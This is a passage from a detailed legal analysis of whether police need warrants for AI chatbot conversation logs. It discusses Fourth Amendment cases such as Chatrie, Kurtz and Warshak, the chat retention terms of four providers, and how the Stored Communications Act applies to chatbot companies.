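Prosecutors can also compare the chatbot to a confidant who talks to the police. In *Hoffa v. United States* (1966), the union leader Jimmy Hoffa discussed bribing jurors in front of Edward Partin, a colleague who was reporting to federal agents. The Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not protect Hoffa's mistaken belief that Partin would keep quiet. In *United States v. White* (1971), an informant wore a hidden radio transmitter that let agents listen to his conversations with a drug suspect. The Court allowed the evidence, though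 no opinion won a majority. Alito cited *White* in *Chatrie* for the rule that people generally have no expectation of privacy in what they say face to face to someone else.

The comparison is plausible because people do confide in chatbots. Suarez and Mieczkowski think chat logs are such good evidence because users write to a chatbot as they would to a confidant.

But Partin chose to inform on Hoffa, whereas a company that receives a warrant or subpoena must obey it or challenge it in court. The informant cases therefore fit a provider's own decision to report a conversation much better than they fit a government demand. If an employee reads a flagged chat and calls the police, the user is in roughly Hoffa's position.

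The weakness in this reply is that the Court has already extended the reasoning of its informant cases to compelled disclosure. The banks in *Miller* had received subpoenas, yet Justice Powell cited *White*, an informant case, when he wrote that a depositor "takes the risk" of exposure. A chat user therefore cannot rely on the difference between choice and compulsion unless he can also show that chats, like location records, fall outside *Miller*.

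### Optional use and the limit to location

The government can also argue that nobody needs a chatbot. Kagan gave two answers to the same argument about Location History, but only one helps chat users much. The other, that Google had pressed people to turn the service on, is weaker for chatbots because users usually seek them out and type every word themselves, knowing that the words go to a company's computers.

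Her refusal to make protection depend on how many people use a feature does help them. Students could easily come to use chatbots heavily while pensioners hardly use them at all, and a rule that protected only the students' chats would be very hard to defend.

A more serious obstacle to protecting chats is that the Supreme Court held only that police conduct a search when they obtain a phone's historical location. Alito, in a passage that no other justice joined, thought Google search histories still fell squarely within the third-party doctrine. Pfefferkorn recalls that many lower courts read *Carpenter* narrowly, and before the *Chatrie* ruling she predicted that whoever disliked the outcome would "split hairs". A trial judge outside the Sixth Circuit could hold that chats are unprotected without contradicting any Supreme Court holding. But Kagan treated email as an obvious example of private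 material, so the judge would still have to explain why typing a prompt differs from typing an email.

Chat users would have a better chance in the Supreme Court. Justice Kagan wrote for a five-justice majority, and Justice Gorsuch would abandon the third-party doctrine. He would ask whether the chats were the user's property, and The National Law Review's *Chatrie + the Shrinking Third-Party Doctrine* (2026) points out that a company's contracts would then matter more. Justice Barrett dissented, reasoning that Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed his public movements, which leaves her view of private writing open. If the same justices reason the same way, the Court will probably protect the content of chats.

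### Search queries and *Commonwealth v. Kurtz*

Search queries are the closest thing to chats that courts have considered, because in both the user types words into a company's own system, which sends back an answer.

In *Commonwealth v. Kurtz*, Pennsylvania police were looking for a man who had sexually assaulted a woman. They suspected that he had looked her up beforehand, so they obtained a warrant ordering Google to identify anyone who had searched for her name or address. Google reported two searches for the address a few hours before the attack and supplied an IP address, which led police to the home of John Kurtz, whom they had not previously suspected. They watched him and obtained his DNA, which matched evidence from the crime. Kurtz argued that the warrant lacked probable cause. The prosecution replied that the warrant's validity did not matter because he had no Fourth Amendment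 rights in his search terms.

On 16 December 2025, three of the Pennsylvania Supreme Court's seven justices concluded that users generally lack a reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected searches. Three others upheld the warrant on probable cause, and one dissented. Justice Sallie Mundy, one of the three who relied on probable cause, wrote that she would agree about privacy if she had to decide the question, but she declined to cast the fourth vote needed for a majority. Some commentators have overstated the decision. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *SCOTUS Hears the Next Big Fourth Amendment Fight Over Digital Location Data* (2026), for instance, reported the three justices' conclusion about privacy as what the court "held".

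Justice David Wecht, who wrote for the three, thought using the internet is a choice in a way that carrying a phone is not. *Are There Fourth Amendment Rights in Google Search Terms?* (2025), a Volokh Conspiracy post by Kerr, reproduces his reasoning at length. Wecht wrote that people willingly send data to a company each time they press "Enter". He reasoned that they could instead research dinosaurs at a library or call a restaurant, and that those who want privacy can shield their browsing history. He added that Google had told users it would collect their data and give it to police in response to an enforceable warrant.

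Justice Donohue (2025), in *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. John Edward Kurtz*, disagreed that people who use search engines have no reasonable expectation of privacy, though she relied mainly on the state constitution. She noted that Google handles 85% to 90% of US searches and called Wecht's view "untethered to the realities of everyday life".

No later ruling in *Kurtz* has been found, but *Chatrie* has badly weakened Wecht's account of the Fourth Amendment. He treated pressing "Enter" as a voluntary disclosure, but six months later Kagan wrote that almost everything people do on a smartphone requires a similar act. His library example fails for the same reason, since a person could also post a letter instead of sending an email. Kurtz's conviction does not depend on this point, because three justices found probable cause. Pennsylvania's courts can still read their own constitution more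 narrowly than the federal one, but that question is open because Wecht did not have a majority.

Colorado's Supreme Court went the other way in *People v. Seymour* (2023). It held that police who copy a person's search history seize his property under the Fourth Amendment and search him under the state constitution. Kerr was not persuaded about the seizure, though Gorsuch later cited the ruling in *Chatrie* to support his own property theory. Kerr thought the privacy question was close even on his own reading of *Carpenter*. *Chatrie* has since rejected his view that people who opt in to a service lose protection, which strengthens the argument for protecting search histories.

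If courts protect search queries, they will have little reason not to protect chats, which usually reveal more. Even if courts do not protect queries, a chat user can argue that a long exchange resembles correspondence more than a few words in a search box do. In *Seymour*, the Colorado court said that judges must apply the warrant rules with "scrupulous exactitude" when a government search touches on free expression. Suarez and Mieczkowski think this point applies more strongly to prompts than to keywords.

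### A saved chat, a temporary chat and an agent

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how to leave a violent partner, and the conversation stays in her account. It reveals her relationship, fears and plans, so it easily meets the first of Kagan's tests. It should also meet the test of not being "truly shared," because she typed it to get advice and can return to it as she would to a journal. The government's best reply is that the provider was the recipient, but *Chatrie* has weakened that argument. Police should also need a warrant for a chat in the same account about converting cups to grams, since Kagan refused to let protection depend on how much a search reveals.

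Suppose she uses a temporary chat. According to The Star's *AI complicates old Internet privacy risks* (2026), OpenAI says these conversations do not appear in a user's ChatGPT history. The content is just as revealing as in an ordinary chat. She cannot reread the log later, so it is less like a journal, but phone users never consult cell-site records either, and the Court protected those in *Carpenter*. She has also taken a step to keep the chat private, much as the caller in *Katz* closed the door of the phone booth. Even Wecht might accept this, since he thought people who wanted privacy should shield their browsing.

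The bigger problem for temporary chats is that a government preservation request can override the setting, as *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* warns. The Fourth Amendment may determine what police need in order to read a chat, but it does not require the provider to delete it.

The question is harder for agents, which are chatbots that carry out tasks for the user. Suppose a patient asks one to arrange an appointment with a specialist. It reads her email and calendar, then sends her diagnosis and some dates to a booking company through a plug-in, which is software that connects the chatbot to an outside service. The Perkins Coie panel cautioned that a court might find no reasonable expectation of privacy in such a case, because so many companies may have access to the data.

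The answer should depend on whose copy police want. She meant the booking company to see and use the details it received, so she shared them in Kagan's ordinary sense. The company's record of the appointment looks like the bank's records in *Miller*, so the government has a fair argument for getting it without a warrant. But police should still need a warrant for the copy in her chat log. In *Warshak*, the Sixth Circuit required a warrant for the email provider's copy even though the sender had shared the email with its recipient. The panel's warning is therefore sound for the booking company's records but probably too pessimistic for the chatbot provider's.

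Her position would be even stronger if the agent chose the plug-in itself and sent the company details without her knowledge. Kagan's point that Google had not told users how closely it would track them would apply equally to someone who did not know where her diagnosis had gone.

Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action in which two users allege that OpenAI lets people at outside companies review conversations without consent. If that is true, prosecutors could compare the reviewers to the bank employees who saw Miller's cheques. Users could reply with *Stoner v. California* (1964), in which the Supreme Court held that a hotel clerk could not consent to a police search of a guest's room, even though guests expect cleaners to enter.

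### Names, IP addresses and other non-content records

The third-party doctrine still largely applies to non-content records. A user's name and payment details resemble the bank records in *Miller*, and IP addresses and login times resemble the dialled numbers in *Smith*. Kerr considers this kind of account information unprotected. In *United States v. Hood* (2019), the First Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that a user of the messaging app Kik had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his IP addresses. The *Chatrie* majority overruled none of these cases, so a court will probably not require a warrant when police want only the name and login IP address behind an account.

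A court that protects a chat should also protect the conversation title and saved memories that the software generates from it, even though these records look like account data.

Location is the clearest exception. If a ChatGPT user shares her phone's precise GPS position and police obtain a history of it from OpenAI, that comes very close to what the Court held was a search in *Chatrie*. Months of IP addresses are a borderline case. A single address may only help to identify an account, but a long series can show when someone was at home, at work or at a partner's flat. Prosecutors would say that IP addresses give only a rough location, but so did the cell-site records that the Court protected in *Carpenter*.

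## What users expect and what the terms say

Courts protect an expectation of privacy only if it is reasonable. Prosecutors who want to show that a chatbot user had no reasonable expectation can start with the terms the user accepted, though few people read them. The terms also determine how much of a conversation still exists when police ask for it.

### What four providers keep

Providers revise their terms often. OpenAI last updated its US privacy policy on 10 September 2026. Anthropic's main revision took effect on 8 July, though ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Privacy Policy* (2026) recorded a new effective date in September. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) dates from October, as do the *Terms of Service* (2026) of SpaceXSI (formerly xAI), which cover Grok.

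| Provider | If the user does nothing | If the user deletes a chat | Private or temporary chats | Training on chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Keeps the chat until the user deletes it | Removes it within 30 days, with exceptions | Deletes them within 30 days, with exceptions | Yes, unless the user opts out |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Keeps the chat as long as "reasonably necessary" | Removes it within 30 days, with exceptions | Does not train on them | Yes, unless the user opts out, and some chats even then |
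| Google (Gemini) | Deletes the chat after 18 months, or after a period the user picks | Keeps chats that human reviewers have seen for up to three years | Keeps them for 72 hours | Yes, while the "Keep activity" setting is on |
| SpaceXSI (Grok) | Sets no fixed period in its terms | Removes it within 30 days, unless the law requires otherwise | Removes them on the same schedule | The user can choose when logged in |

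The exceptions to deletion matter most for the chats police are likely to want. OpenAI may keep content it has banned for breaking its rules, and it may keep data after receiving a subpoena. Anthropic's two-year retention period for flagged chats has a similar effect. A deleted chat about a recipe will probably be gone within about two months, while a deleted chat about making a weapon may be kept longer.

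Users can also preserve a chat by accident. If someone rates one of Claude's answers, Anthropic may store the whole conversation with the rating for five years. Google keeps reviewed feedback and the related conversations for up to three years, though it disconnects them from the user's account. A warrant that names an account might therefore miss Google's copies, but the text may still reveal who wrote it.

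Google is the most direct about people reading chats. Its reviewers, some of whom work for outside companies, read a sample of Gemini conversations to improve its products. Google asks users not to enter confidential information they would not want a reviewer to see. Turning off "Keep activity" stops that kind of review, but reviewers may still read chats for safety reasons. SpaceXSI reserves the right to have "authorized personnel" review content for purposes that include improving its products and investigating misuse. OpenAI describes "monitoring any Content" on its platforms to prevent fraud and misuse, but does not specify in that passage how much of the monitoring people do.

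The companies also reserve different powers to give data to authorities. Until July, Anthropic's policy let it disclose data to regulators in response to their requests or to help with investigations. According to ConductAtlas, the new wording requires a good-faith belief that disclosure is reasonably necessary for a listed purpose, such as complying with an "enforceable governmental request", preventing serious harm to people or property, or dealing with illegal activity. Official requests must now be enforceable, but the list still leaves Anthropic plenty of room to use its own judgement. Google's general privacy policy, which ConductAtlas also tracks, has a similar good-faith clause. SpaceXSI's terms give it a licence to use people's prompts to comply with "law enforcement requests or requirements", which could include requests it doesn't have to obey.

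OpenAI's privacy policy allows more disclosure than its rules for responding to police, which normally require a warrant for content. The company can change either document, so the warrant requirement is a company practice that currently benefits users, not a constitutional limit.

### What users seem to expect

In 2025, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would otherwise have erased, and the reaction gives some idea of what people thought deletion meant. VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* (2025) reports that OpenAI had been keeping deleted and temporary chats since mid-May but did not tell users until 5 June. One user asked how a chat could be "deleted" if the company had to retain it, and another comment drew more than a million views. People who complain online are not a representative sample, but their complaints make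 sense only if they had believed that deleting a chat erased it.

Evidence about what people believe would settle only part of the legal question. In his *Katz* concurrence, Justice Harlan asked both whether a person actually expected privacy and whether society would recognise that expectation as reasonable. A user can misunderstand how a service works and still have a reasonable claim that police should get a warrant.

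Users may also not know that other companies can receive parts of their conversations. Websites commonly include trackers, code that reports visitors' activity to advertising or analytics firms. Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Conversations*, typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 popular chatbot sites and recorded the traffic leaving the browser. Seventeen sites sent information to at least one outside company, and 15 sent the conversation's address or identifier. Three (Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn) sent readable text from both the prompt and the reply to Microsoft Clarity, a tool that lets a site's owner replay what visitors did. Gemini, Meta AI and Duck.ai contacted no outside companies, although Gemini sent data to Google's own analytics service.

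Conversation titles leak more easily than prompts because chatbot sites often put the title in the name of the web page, which trackers routinely collect. Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2027), in *Penny for Your Prompts*, tested 42 chatbot sites in May 2026, including services for health, legal and educational questions. Of these, 21 sent conversation titles to trackers and nine sent the user's exact prompts. Among the general-purpose sites, 11 of the 13 that leaked conversational material also gave trackers the user's email address, so the recipient could link the topic to a person.

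These tests recorded what left the browser on particular days, and they missed anything the companies exchanged directly between their servers. They do not show how long the recipients kept the data or whether police have ever asked for it. Both teams tested websites, not phone apps. Bekos and colleagues accepted every cookie prompt, so more cautious users might leak less data.

If an analytics firm holds the title of a conversation, investigators may be able to get it from that firm without going through the chatbot provider or its warrant policy. Prosecutors could also argue that the user had shared the title with the firm. That argument is weak because the user did not know the firm was involved, and in *Chatrie* Justice Kagan gave weight to what Google had failed to tell people. The provider can be criticised for leaking data to an advertiser, but the leak is a poor reason to say that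 the user consented to a police search.

### Whether accepting the terms gives up protection

In *Warshak*, the internet provider, NuVox, had a contract that let it access subscribers' information to run and protect its service. The Sixth Circuit held that neither the ability to read someone's emails nor a limited right to do so ends the sender's expectation of privacy. In *Katz*, the Supreme Court ruled for Katz even though telephone companies could already listen to some calls to protect their equipment from misuse.

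In *Warshak*, though, the Sixth Circuit accepted that a subscriber agreement might sometimes be sweeping enough to defeat the expectation of privacy, and gave the example of a provider that declares its intention to "audit, inspect, and monitor" its customers' emails. OpenAI's phrase about monitoring any content comes close to that, and Google's warning about human reviewers is plainer still. A prosecutor would quote both to argue that, under *Warshak*, a chatbot user had no reasonable expectation of privacy.

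The Supreme Court's ruling in *Byrd v. United States* (2018) makes that argument harder. Terrence Byrd was driving a car rented by a friend, and the rental agreement did not list him as a driver. Pennsylvania state troopers stopped him, searched the boot without a warrant and found heroin and body armour. The government argued that an unauthorised driver could have no expectation of privacy in the car. The Court unanimously held that someone in lawful possession of a rental car generally has one, even if the agreement does not list them as a driver. Such restrictions mainly decide who pays when something goes wrong. Justice Kennedy pointed out that rental contracts also forbid things like driving on unpaved roads, and few people would think that a driver who did so had lost his privacy.

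*Byrd* suggests that a person who breaks a chatbot's rules, for instance by asking for help with a fraud, does not lose Fourth Amendment protection for that reason alone. It would not help someone who had broken into another person's account, since the Court distinguished a lawful driver from a car thief. But *Byrd* concerned a broken promise, and a privacy policy is different because it gives the user advance notice that someone else may look at the chats.

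In *United States v. Maher* (2024), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, held that Google's terms of service did not end Ryan Maher's expectation of privacy against the government. The terms warned that Google might review content and report illegal material, and the trial court had thought Maher lost his expectation of privacy by accepting them. Google's software had matched a file in his email account to a known image of child sexual abuse by comparing hashes, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. Google reported the match, and a police investigator opened the file without a warrant, though no Google employee had looked at it. The Second Circuit found that opening the file was an unlawful search, but it let the evidence in because the officers had acted in good faith.

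Chatbot terms give prosecutors a somewhat stronger argument than Google's terms did in *Maher*. Google told its email users only that it "may" review their content, but it tells Gemini users that people do read some of their chats. Even so, the reasoning of *Maher* should carry over, because a user who lets a company check chats for quality or abuse has not obviously agreed to let the police read them. Most of the clauses about authorities also help the user. A promise to comply with "enforceable" requests refers to demands that the law requires the company to obey, which leaves open what the Fourth Amendment requires for a demand to be lawful.

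In *Chatrie*, the government cited Google's documents to argue that Chatrie had authorised the company to "collect, retain, and use" his location, while the majority looked at the Google prompt that had persuaded people to turn the service on. The Supreme Court therefore gave more weight to what users saw when they made the choice than to what they had formally accepted. On that approach, a warning buried in a privacy policy should count for little. A notice above the chat box would count for more, which gives providers a perverse incentive to be less candid.

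Terms matter most under Justice Gorsuch's property theory, and the companies' terms differ. SpaceXSI tells users that they own their prompts and Grok's replies, which would help them argue that the log is one of their "effects". But users also grant the company a perpetual and irrevocable right to use their prompts "for any purpose", including displaying them in public forums. With those rights, the company looks more like a co-owner than like Gorsuch's valet. SpaceXSI also claims ownership of usage data, meaning diagnostic and technical information about how people use the service, so a user relying on property law would probably have a decent claim to the conversation but almost none to the record of when it took place.

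Kerr's view that private contracts neither create nor eliminate Fourth Amendment rights avoids these difficulties. It is also fair to both sides, because if a company's promise of secrecy cannot create the right, as *Miller* implies, its disclaimer should not be able to eliminate it.

### Which choices remove the record

Most privacy settings limit what a company does with a chat and leave the chat itself on the server, where police can demand it.

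| Choice | Effect on the stored chat |
|---|---|
| Opting out of training | Usually none |
| Temporary or private chat | Shortens storage, at some providers to days and at others to weeks |
| Deleting a chat | Removes it after a delay, unless an exception applies |
| Business account | The provider still keeps it, and the employer may be able to read it |
| Zero-retention agreement | The provider stores no lasting copy, unless an exception applies |
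| Encryption with a key only the user holds | The provider stores text it cannot read |
| Model on the user's own computer | The provider has nothing |

Opting out of training is the setting most likely to mislead people. It keeps a conversation out of future models, but OpenAI still stores the chat in the user's account until the user deletes it. Google is an exception because its "Keep activity" setting controls both storage and training. When a user turns it off, Google keeps new chats for 72 hours instead of the default 18 months and doesn't train on them unless the user submits feedback.

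How long a company keeps temporary chats can decide whether a warrant finds anything. Suppose police serve a warrant 11 days after someone has a temporary chat. A Gemini chat should be gone by then, while OpenAI may still have a ChatGPT one. If police had sent a preservation request the day after the chat, both would probably survive.

Deletion also removes only the copy the provider controls, not details the chatbot has sent to an outside service. Google warns that erasing Gemini activity does not erase what its other products, such as YouTube, have saved.

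Business accounts are less private than many employees think. OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default, but administrators of a ChatGPT business account can read what employees type. Investigators may therefore be able to get a chat from the employer without going to OpenAI. At SpaceXSI, signing up with a work email address can be enough to link a personal account to the employer's.

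Some business customers pay for zero data retention, under which the provider agrees not to keep prompts and replies. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives 30 days as the normal limit for customers who connect their own software to Claude, and lists zero-retention agreements among the exceptions. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) explains that since 9 June 2026 Anthropic has kept every prompt and reply from its strongest models, the Mythos class, for 30 days, even for customers with these agreements. The company says it does this because some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question until one works.

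In the same document, Anthropic gives these customers safeguards that it does not extend to consumers. By default, no employee can read the stored text, and each time reviewers open it, the access is recorded in a log they cannot alter. These measures protect customers from curious staff, but they do not stop a court from ordering disclosure, and Anthropic keeps data past the 30-day limit when the law requires it. When customers use Claude through Amazon's cloud service, Amazon stores their data, so investigators might have to serve legal demands on Amazon instead.

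A contract also cannot protect people from software that collects more than they realise. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reports a test in which Grok Build, a coding tool, uploaded 5.1 gigabytes of data for a task that needed 192 kilobytes. Elon Musk promised to delete everything users had uploaded up to that point. Until the company did so, the government could have obtained the files from its servers with a warrant.

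Encryption is harder for chatbots than for messaging apps. A messaging company can carry a scrambled message that only the recipient can open, but a chatbot has to process the prompt in readable form to answer it. A service can still encrypt the saved conversation afterwards with a key that only the user holds. The company could then give police only an unreadable copy of the conversation, though it could still hand over the user's name, payment details and login times. This works only if the company keeps no readable copy, which users usually cannot check.

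A model that runs entirely on the user's own computer avoids the problem because no provider receives the prompt. The chat may still be on the computer's disk, but police would ordinarily need a warrant to search the device, and searching it without the owner finding out is hard.

In July 2025, Google moved Location History data from its servers to users' devices, and it told the Supreme Court that it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. The change came six years after the Midlothian robbery, too late to help Chatrie, but it protects later users more completely than his victory does, because even with a warrant, police cannot get records from Google that it does not have.

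### The proposal for an "AI privilege"

In June 2025, while OpenAI was objecting to the order to keep deleted chats, its chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed an "AI privilege" and said that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. A privilege is a rule of evidence that lets people refuse to reveal certain confidential conversations, such as those with their lawyer. It is stronger than a warrant requirement because probable cause is enough for a warrant but does not normally override a privilege. Altman's proposal would therefore prevent courts from obtaining some chats even when they contain good evidence of a crime.

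Congress or a state legislature could create a privilege for AI chats. Federal judges could too, because the Federal Rules of Evidence let them develop privileges case by case. The Supreme Court recognized a privilege for psychotherapy this way in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), reasoning that patients will not speak frankly if a court can later read the notes. It added that courts lose little evidence as a result, because without the privilege patients would not have made the damaging statements.

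The main weakness in the case for an AI privilege is that hundreds of millions of people already confide in chatbots without one, so a privilege would hide evidence that exists now. Supporters can answer that many of these people do not know the risk and may become more guarded as prosecutors use more chats in court. Surveys and usage data could test whether they do.

Another objection is that AI providers do not have the professional duties of therapists and lawyers, who must keep secrets or risk a regulator ending their careers. OpenAI reserves the right to train on users' chats unless they opt out, and it personalises the advertisements it shows on its cheaper plans. A legislature could reasonably make a company give up some of those uses before granting its customers a privilege. It would also have to decide which chats to cover, since few people would want a privilege for every request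 to a chatbot, and someone would have to read the chats to separate the medical questions from the rest.

Altman's proposal would also help OpenAI by giving it a reason to refuse demands from people suing it. The idea may still be sound, but OpenAI's interest is a reason to examine who would control the privilege. With lawyers and doctors, it belongs to the client or patient. Existing privileges are unlikely to fill the gap in the meantime. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a federal judge in Manhattan refused to treat a defendant's exchanges with Claude as privileged.

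## What the Stored Communications Act requires

A user whose constitutional argument fails may still have an argument under the Stored Communications Act. The Act matters most where judges are unsure how the Constitution applies. Congress wrote it in 1986 to cover two kinds of computer business, and a chatbot company does not exactly fit either one.

### Sections 2702 and 2703

Section 2702 bars companies that serve the public from knowingly disclosing the contents of a customer's stored communications to anyone, with exceptions such as the customer's consent and certain emergencies. These companies also may not volunteer non-content records to a government agency, with similar exceptions, but may give them to a private company.

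Section 2703 sets out what an agency must obtain to compel disclosure, and a demand that satisfies it is one of the exceptions to section 2702. So if a detective asks OpenAI for a suspect's chats with no warrant and no emergency, section 2702 normally requires the company to refuse. If the detective then gets a warrant, section 2703 requires the company to comply. The Act gives private litigants no equivalent way to compel disclosure. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) cites four court decisions that found no exception for civil discovery in section 2702.

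Section 2702 applies only to companies that serve the public, so it does not stop an employer that runs its own chatbot for staff from giving an employee's chats to the police. If the employer buys ChatGPT business accounts instead, the section applies to OpenAI but not to the employer, whose administrators can read the chats.

### Which kind of service a chatbot is

The Act covers two kinds of provider. An electronic communication service gives its users "the ability to send or receive wire or electronic communications", as email companies do. A remote computing service offers the public "computer storage or processing services" over a network. In 1986, a typical customer of a remote computing service was a hospital or bank that sent its records to an outside firm's mainframe for processing.

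Under the Stored Communications Act, the same company can be an electronic communication service for some messages and a remote computing service for others. In *Crispin v. Christian Audigier* (2010), a federal court in California put Facebook and MySpace in the first category for messages the recipient had not yet opened, and in the second for messages the recipient had opened and kept.

A chatbot fits better in the remote computing category, because the user sends text to a distant computer that processes it and stores the result. The Act's rules for these services also cover material "created by means of computer processing of communications received" from the customer. That language describes a chatbot's reply fairly well, although the drafters were probably thinking of tasks such as payroll processing.

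It is harder to argue that a chatbot is an electronic communication service. Its users send and receive messages, but so do people who buy plane tickets online. Passengers sued JetBlue under the Act because a defence contractor had received their booking data. In 2005 a federal court in New York dismissed the claim, holding that an airline does not become an electronic communication service by running a website through which customers contact it.

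OpenAI has a better argument than JetBlue did, because people use ChatGPT specifically to exchange messages. ChatGPT's group chats, in which several people write to each other and to the chatbot, are even closer to ordinary messaging. But in a one-to-one chat, the user's internet provider carries the prompt, and OpenAI only receives and answers it.

The Perkins Coie panel thought many chatbots were probably both kinds of service. Colorado Lawyer leans toward the same view, reasoning that chatbot companies transmit messages, as email companies do, and also store them to show users their history and to improve the model. Storing messages for the user's benefit is a good reason to call the company a remote computing service, but storing them to improve the model is a weak one. A California court has since treated a company's own use of its customers' messages as a reason the Act does not cover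 the company.

### Whether prompts and replies are "contents"

The Act's strictest rules apply only to the contents of electronic communications. Richard Salgado and Stephanie Pell, in a paper that Pfefferkorn quotes, use the Act's legislative history to argue that a prompt sent to an AI service qualifies "even if there is no second party or communicant". The statutory definition supports them because it covers any transfer of writing, images, sounds or data by wire or similar means and does not require a human recipient.

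The website cases that Pfefferkorn cites also support treating chat logs as contents. Judges have disagreed about which parts of an exchange with a website count as contents, but some have included search queries and the details people type into online forms. She counts the chatbot's reply as contents because it also conveys the meaning of an exchange.

That is firmer support than the Colorado Lawyer article draws from *Frank v. Gaos*, in which users sued Google for passing their search queries to other websites. The article treats the eventual settlement as recognition that queries are contents, but a settlement doesn't decide legal questions, and the Supreme Court sent the case back in 2019 without ruling on this one.

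A prosecutor could answer that these definitions protect messages a company carries or keeps for someone else, and that OpenAI is itself the recipient of a prompt. Section 2702 gives this argument some support, because it lets a provider disclose a communication with the consent of an "addressee or intended recipient". If OpenAI is the addressee, it could consent to its own disclosure, and the prohibition would not protect chats.

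The objection that a provider is itself an addressee of its users' chats is stronger if the provider is treated as an electronic communication service than if it is treated as a remote computing service. A firm must receive its customers' data to process it, and the Act's remote computing rules expressly cover communications received by electronic transmission from a customer. If receiving them made the firm an addressee, Congress would have forbidden disclosure in one clause and allowed it in another. A court that takes the objection seriously should therefore still find that the Act covers chats as material held by a remote computing service.

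As of spring 2026, when Colorado Lawyer went to press, no reported decision had settled whether the Act protects AI chat logs. The Perkins Coie panel favoured protection but conceded that the Act's technical and outdated definitions might lead a court to disagree. Federal investigators have not had to choose between the Act's two categories, electronic communication services and remote computing services. The Homeland Security affidavit for ChatGPT records cited the subsections for both.

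### The 180-day rule

The choice of label matters because section 2703 treats the two kinds of service differently.

| Who holds the content | What section 2703 requires as written |
|---|---|
| Electronic communication service, 180 days or less | A search warrant |
| Electronic communication service, more than 180 days | A warrant, or a subpoena or 2703(d) order with notice to the user |
| Remote computing service, any age | A warrant, or a subpoena or 2703(d) order with notice to the user |

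An agency can often delay the notice, for up to 90 days at a time. To get a private chat from January, the government would need a warrant in March but perhaps only a subpoena in September. If the chatbot company is only a remote computing service, the Act's text would allow a subpoena the day after the chat. Users' best argument that the Act covers them is that the company is a remote computing service, but that classification gives them weaker protection against the government.

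*Impractical and Unconstitutional* (McCutcheon, 2024) traces the 180-day rule partly to the third-party doctrine and partly to the idea of abandonment. Mail that nobody collects from the post office for a year looks abandoned, and Congress treated old messages on a company's computer similarly. As McCutcheon argues, the analogy fails for online records because they stay with the company however often the customer uses them. If a person returned to a chat about a chronic illness every week for a year, the early messages would still be more than 180 days old.

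The Justice Department has said that the rule has no principled basis. After the Sixth Circuit's ruling in *Warshak*, the department began using warrants for email in all its criminal cases, and it made this its policy in 2013. Providers then began to insist on warrants nationwide, not only in the Sixth Circuit's four states. Pfefferkorn describes OpenAI's refusal to release content without a warrant as standard among technology companies since that ruling.

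Congress has not made the same change, so the 180-day rule is still in section 2703. The House of Representatives voted 419 to 0 in 2016 for a bill that would have required a warrant for content of any age, and passed a similar one in 2017, but neither became law. The Securities and Exchange Commission had objected that civil regulators like it cannot get search warrants.

The text of the Stored Communications Act clearly requires a warrant only for recent content held by an electronic communication service. For other content, the requirement comes from *Warshak*, official policy and providers' refusals to disclose content without a warrant. A judge who found no Fourth Amendment protection for chats could therefore allow a subpoena for many of them without departing from the statute. Pfefferkorn is right about practice but slightly overstates the statute when she writes that the Act requires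 a warrant for prompts and replies.

### One account, item by item

Suppose a roofer has discussed his work with a chatbot for two years, and police suspect him of faking storm damage for insurance money. The table is based on the assumption that the Act covers the company that runs the chatbot.

| What police want | What the Act's text requires | What they will probably need | How certain |
|---|---|---|---|
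| Name and means of payment | Subpoena | Subpoena | Settled, because section 2703 lists both |
| Log of IP addresses | Subpoena for the addresses used at login, 2703(d) order for fuller activity logs | The same | Settled under the Act, but a long log may raise a constitutional question |
| Chat titles | The rules for content if a title reveals the subject of the chat, otherwise a 2703(d) order | Warrant | Likely, but no known ruling |
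| Chat text | Warrant for some recent chats, possibly a subpoena or 2703(d) order with notice for the rest | Warrant | Very likely, though the reason is mostly *Warshak* and provider policy |
| Uploaded photograph of a roof | Probably a subpoena or 2703(d) order with notice, whatever its age | Warrant | Very likely, since courts have protected files in online storage |
| Memory summary | The rules for content if it reveals what he said, otherwise a 2703(d) order | Warrant | The least certain |

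The memory summary is hard to classify because the user did not write it. If it reads "owns a roofing firm, worried about an insurer's audit", a prosecutor could call it a customer profile, and so a record the government can obtain with a 2703(d) order. But the company's software made the summary by processing what the roofer typed, and the Act's remote computing rules cover material made that way. The summary also reveals the substance of his chats, so a court should treat it as content.

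In practice, the uncertainty makes little difference to an officer who gets a warrant for the chat text, since the warrant can also cover other items such as titles and memories. It matters when police have too little evidence for a warrant and seek the titles or memories with an order that requires less evidence.

### *Snap v. Superior Court*

All of this assumes that the Act still covers a company that uses the chats for its own purposes. A California murder case has put that in doubt.

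Prosecutors charged Adrian Pina with murdering his brother Samuel and attempting to murder another man. According to Justia's summary of the appeal, *Snap, Inc. v. Superior Court*, Pina's lawyers subpoenaed Snap and Meta for Samuel's social media posts and messages from the two years before his death, hoping to show that Samuel was violent. Snap refused, Meta ignored the subpoena, and the trial judge ordered both companies to comply.

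In July 2024 the California Court of Appeal held that the Act did not bar disclosure of the messages, because both companies can access and use their customers' information for their own business purposes. The court wanted the trial judge to examine the messages in private before the defence could receive them.

The reasoning depends on what the Act means by storage. Its rules for remote computing services protect communications that a company holds "solely for the purpose of providing storage or computer processing services", but not if the customer has authorised the company to access the contents to provide other services. The rules for electronic communication services protect messages in "electronic storage", which includes copies kept for backup. In the Court of Appeal's view, neither set of rules covers messages that a company also keeps for its own business.

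Its reading of the remote computing rules has support in the word "solely". Its reading of "electronic storage" is weaker, because Congress did not use "solely" there, and a company can keep a message as a backup while also using it to target advertisements. The *Letter of Amici Curiae* (2024) from EFF and the Center for Democracy & Technology similarly argues that Snap and Meta store messages at least partly for backup.

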